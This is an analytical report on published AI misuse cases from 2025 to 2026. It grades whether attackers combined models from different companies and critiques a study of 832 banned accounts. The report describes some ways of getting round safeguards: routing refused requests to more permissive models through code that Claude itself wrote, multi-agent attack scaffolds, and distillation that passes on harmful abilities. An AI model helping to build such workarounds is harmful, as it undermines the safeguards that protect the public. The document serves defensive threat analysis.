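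The table grades thirteen cases. OpenAI published the October 2025 and February 2026 cases. The September 2026 cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An influence operation is a covert attempt to shape public opinion, usually using false identities.

| Published | Case | AI tools and their parts in the work | Grade |
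|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | ChatGPT wrote scripts and video prompts; other companies' models apparently made the videos | Handover |
| October 2025 | Chinese-language phishing group | ChatGPT helped with emails and code; the group looked into using DeepSeek for automation | Not established |
| October 2025 | Actor behind the influence operation "A2Z" | ChatGPT in one operation, Claude in another | No combination shown |
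| February 2026 | "No Bell", an influence operation in Africa | ChatGPT wrote articles and image prompts for Google's Gemini, and was asked to edit an image that apparently came from Gemini | Handover |
| February 2026 | Chinese "cyber special operations" | ChatGPT edited status reports; the user claimed that colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen models locally | Side by side, if the claim is true |
| September 2026 | Network of deceptive dating apps | Claude played the fake partners; a smaller model suggested replies for paid workers; a third edited profile pictures | Side by side |
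| September 2026 | Platform for virus researchers | Claude helped with writing and code; other models received requests that Claude would refuse | Handover |
| September 2026 | Surveillance platform in Mali | Claude wrote the software; locally run models produce the intelligence files | Handover |
| September 2026 | Chinese electronic-warfare software | Claude wrote the software; the user connected it to a self-hosted model | Handover |
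| September 2026 | Russian drone-swarm project | Claude wrote the software; a small language model on the drone was to choose its behaviour | Handover |
| September 2026 | Fake news operation in Bangladesh | Claude wrote stories and image prompts; other models probably made the images | Handover |
| September 2026 | French-speaking hacktivist | Claude and unnamed models; agents checked findings from different models | Handover |
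| September 2026 | Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer | Another American company's model solved security problems; Claude graded the answers | Handover |

Nine of the thirteen cases involve a handover, though some of those grades rest on inference. None is a demonstrated joint result.

### Text models that wrote for image and video models

The Stop News operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and asked for video scripts. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each. OpenAI matched one published video to these prompts but could not identify the service that made it.

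Stop News used ChatGPT for the text and another company's tool for the video, but the task did not require tools from two companies. A person can write a video prompt, and one company may sell both kinds of tool. In another operation, linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's own video generator. Stop News may still have had a reason to use another company's tool.

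The work also achieved little. The most popular video on the operation's TikTok channel had 63,300 views, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the videos spread beyond the operation's own channels. The Bangladeshi case is similar but less certain, because Anthropic inferred that the operator used other models. Claude does not generate images, and the operator had asked it to write at least 1,500 image prompts.

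### Models that built software for other models

In Mali, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Language models running on the service's own computers can write an intelligence file on any phone number, and the software does not require the user to provide a court order.

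Claude had in effect built a scaffold for another model. It did much the same for the electronic-warfare software, which ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites as targets. It also did so for the drone swarm, which its developers tested in simulation and on real circuit boards. In each project, once the software was built, the second model could keep working without Claude.

Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the engineering work but left the platform running. This kind of case fits the monotonicity assumption, that attackers never lose what they have gained, better than one in which the attacker needs continuous access to a company's model.

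Zhipu's case is the clearest example of work passing between two companies' commercial models. Zhipu gave security problems to another American developer's leading model, then used Claude mainly to evaluate and grade the answers. Its purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Kaunismaa and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that training on a strong model's answers can pass on harmful abilities. Anthropic does not report how much Zhipu's model gained from this campaign.

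### When one model refuses

The virus research platform comes closest to the pattern in the laboratory experiments. In May 2026, an Anthropic safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude.

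The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Later, the developer sent biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also kept helping to edit papers from the research.

So Claude did work that looked acceptable, and the scientists gave the rest to other models. This resembles the division of labour Jones and colleagues tested, but Anthropic did not publish the other models' answers or assess whether they were useful. If one of those models could have done all the work, the scientists gained only convenience from Claude. Anthropic also does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

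A refusal also failed to stop the Chinese influence campaign. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

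A more compliant model may have done the planning, since the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. People may also have done it, since the user described 300 staff working on such operations in that province alone. Real attackers sometimes have colleagues who can do the work instead of a model, a possibility the laboratory experiments left out. The campaign seems to have had little effect, as the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views.

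### Why the reports cannot establish a joint result

To show that an attacker gained something by combining models, someone would have to compare the attacker's success using all the models with the same attacker's success using each one alone. Jones and colleagues made that comparison in their experiments. A company investigating a banned account can't make it, because the company sees one attempt by one attacker and has no way to rerun it with a model removed.

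Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages on dating apps as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them. Recruited workers also appeared in the apps and handled live video calls, which Claude could not do. For the workers' text messages, a smaller model proposed three replies and the worker picked one. Claude, the smaller model and the workers together may have deceived more people than Claude would have alone, but the workers may account for most of the difference. The published account does not separate their contribution from that of the other models.

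In October 2025, OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. One Russian-speaking malware developer had asked ChatGPT for pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves and had then probably assembled them, a step that a weak model performed in some of the experiments. Eleven months later, Anthropic described much larger effects, though none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The effects came from one person being able to get more work done.

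If that is typical, a real joint result would be easy to miss. It would probably look like a familiar attack carried out faster or by fewer people, and investigators would have little reason to suspect that combining tools had made the difference. The absence of demonstrated joint results is therefore weak evidence that they don't occur.

### Several agents are not always several models

Google's reports focus on automation. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first malicious programs it had found that call a language model while running. By November 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with many agents.

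CyberInsider reported one such case from the spring of 2026, in which a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and ready-made instructions for agents. In less than six hours, the attacker built and launched a large operation to steal login details.

A framework with many agents can run on a single model. Anthropic found a weapons group in Yemen that ran several copies of Claude at once and passed work between them. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the first one's code. An evaluation of Claude in a suitable scaffold could have covered this arrangement, and Anthropic could end it alone. Neither is true when attackers combine models from different developers.

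Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI model, actually relied on commercial models and freely available tool connections. Buyers might have thought they were using Xanthorox's own model when they were using one or more models from other companies.

The model a service names may not be the one that answers. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus models, and shown customers the answers as Kimi's. It found that DeepSeek had done something similar with selected users of coding tools. Anthropic competes with both companies, and these findings rest on its own investigation. If they are right, an attacker who seemed to use both Claude and DeepSeek's own service may have received answers from Claude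 both times. An attack graph that treated the two as independent alternatives would be wrong in that case.

### What 832 banned accounts asked Claude to do

Case studies are a poor basis for generalisation because companies choose the most striking ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest public attempt at a more systematic study. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, where all three work, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

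For each account, the team summarised what the user had done, picked out the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics. The median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that such a range might have indicated a well-resourced, experienced group five years earlier.

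Most users wanted help preparing for an attack. About 69% asked for help developing capabilities, usually malware, and 64.7% asked for help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and compared it with the number of techniques the account used. The correlation was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in scores. Lateral movement was a better sign of a high score, as the 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

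One operation, an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, across 13 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security testing tools. Claude could then run those tools, interpret the results and decide what to do next, from reconnaissance to data theft. Most other users asked Claude to write something they would use themselves.

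This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one campaign rather than a comparison of many scaffolds. Anthropic also investigated that campaign in unusual depth, so it probably knew more about the damage than it did for a typical account. The campaign was the highest-scoring operation in the data, but its published description mentions only one AI model, combined with conventional software.

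### How the risk score works

The score adds up three things: the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply instead:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Anthropic wanted a score that would draw attention to cases where a user with clear malicious intent gets working malware from Claude, but Anthropic finds no victim. If the score's three parts are each rated from 0 to 1, such a case might get 0.8, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying the ratings gives 0, so the case would drop off a list of priorities. Adding them gives 1.6 out of a possible 3, so investigators would still see it.

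Guru and colleagues write that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". Unlike the probability of an AND condition, an additive score can be high even when something essential to the attack is missing. Analysts therefore shouldn't use these scores as probabilities in a graph.

The score is also partly circular because it includes an actor's technical skill, so skilled actors would tend to score higher even if skill made no difference to the other components. To check this, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score. Skill correlated at only 0.28 with the remaining score. The ranking of all 832 accounts hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order.

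That check leaves a similar question about techniques open. The team also assigned risk weights to individual techniques, and lateral movement had one of the highest. If these weights feed into an account's score, the finding that lateral movement marks high-risk accounts results at least partly from how the score is calculated.

The sample adds further uncertainty. It includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and that had enough detail for the team to map. Among these, accounts with fuller records would tend to show more techniques and perhaps more evidence of harm, which alone could create some correlation between breadth and score.

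The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

### A list of steps without the links

The mapping records the techniques but not the links between them, which would be the edges of an attack graph. Thirty techniques have 870 possible links from one to another. An account that used all 30 in a single operation, with each step supplying what the next one needed, would have the same list as an account that asked 30 unrelated questions.

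The published mapping alone is therefore not enough to build an attack graph. Similarly, in Holm and Helgeson's tests, Caldera achieved far less than expected from its long list of techniques.

Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover behaviour such as an AI agent running a whole attack. New entries would help investigators describe these cases in a common language. But investigators would also need to record which steps the agent had linked together, because an entry for "an AI agent directed the attack" would not include that information.

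An ordinary attack graph would contain the links but miss the scaffold's effect in the espionage campaign, which was to reduce how much of the work needed people. A skilled human team could have followed the same links without AI, so a graph that marks each step only as possible or impossible looks the same with or without the scaffold. To show the difference, the graph would have to include labour, time or cost.

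### What each company can see

The mapping covers only what people asked Claude to do. It shows no lateral movement for 93.5% of accounts, but those attackers may still have moved to other machines by hand, with conventional software or with another company's model. OpenAI and Google have the same problem with their own services.

Evidence that an attacker used a second model tends to be indirect. OpenAI saw prompts written for video models but not the videos being made. It also saw a group researching DeepSeek but could not confirm that the group used it. Anthropic notes that it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation is live, so it relies on public posts and other organisations to learn what happened next.

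Sometimes a company can't tell whose activity it is seeing. In several of Anthropic's cases, attackers used access stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. SecurityBrief reports a similar case from Google, in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. If an attacker uses one company's model under one victim's name and a second company's model under a different victim's name, neither company has an obvious reason to connect the two.

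Gaps in misuse reports probably make combinations of AI tools look rarer than they are. A company can easily document misuse of its own model, but it notices another company's model only if the attacker mentions it, pastes in its output or leaves traces of it in the code.

### What companies tell one another

In at least one case, the same actor used AI tools from two companies. OpenAI disrupted the influence operation A2Z in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that had used Claude. OpenAI recognised the same actor behind both and said Anthropic's detailed public report made the connection possible. The connection was valuable, but it came after both companies had shut the activity down. The published account doesn't show whether the actor switched to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT or used both at once.

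Private warnings can work sooner. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban. Anthropic investigated and removed an account in Kenya that was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Meta likewise gave OpenAI the lead that uncovered No Bell.

A company that finds misuse can also alert others. Anthropic told other AI developers how the dating-app network was using their models, and gave further details to Apple and Google, whose app stores were involved. It shared its findings on the virus research platform with the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days.

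The public can see that this sharing happens but knows very little about how well it works. The companies publish some technical identifiers, such as website addresses, that others can search for. They rarely disclose how quickly a warning arrived, what it contained or whether the recipient found matching accounts. None of the cases above includes a reconstruction that compares different AI companies' records, which could show whether a result depended on both models.

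Better sharing would not fill every gap. In Mali, and apparently in the Chinese influence operations, the attackers ran the other models on their own computers, so no AI company has a record of the prompts or outputs.
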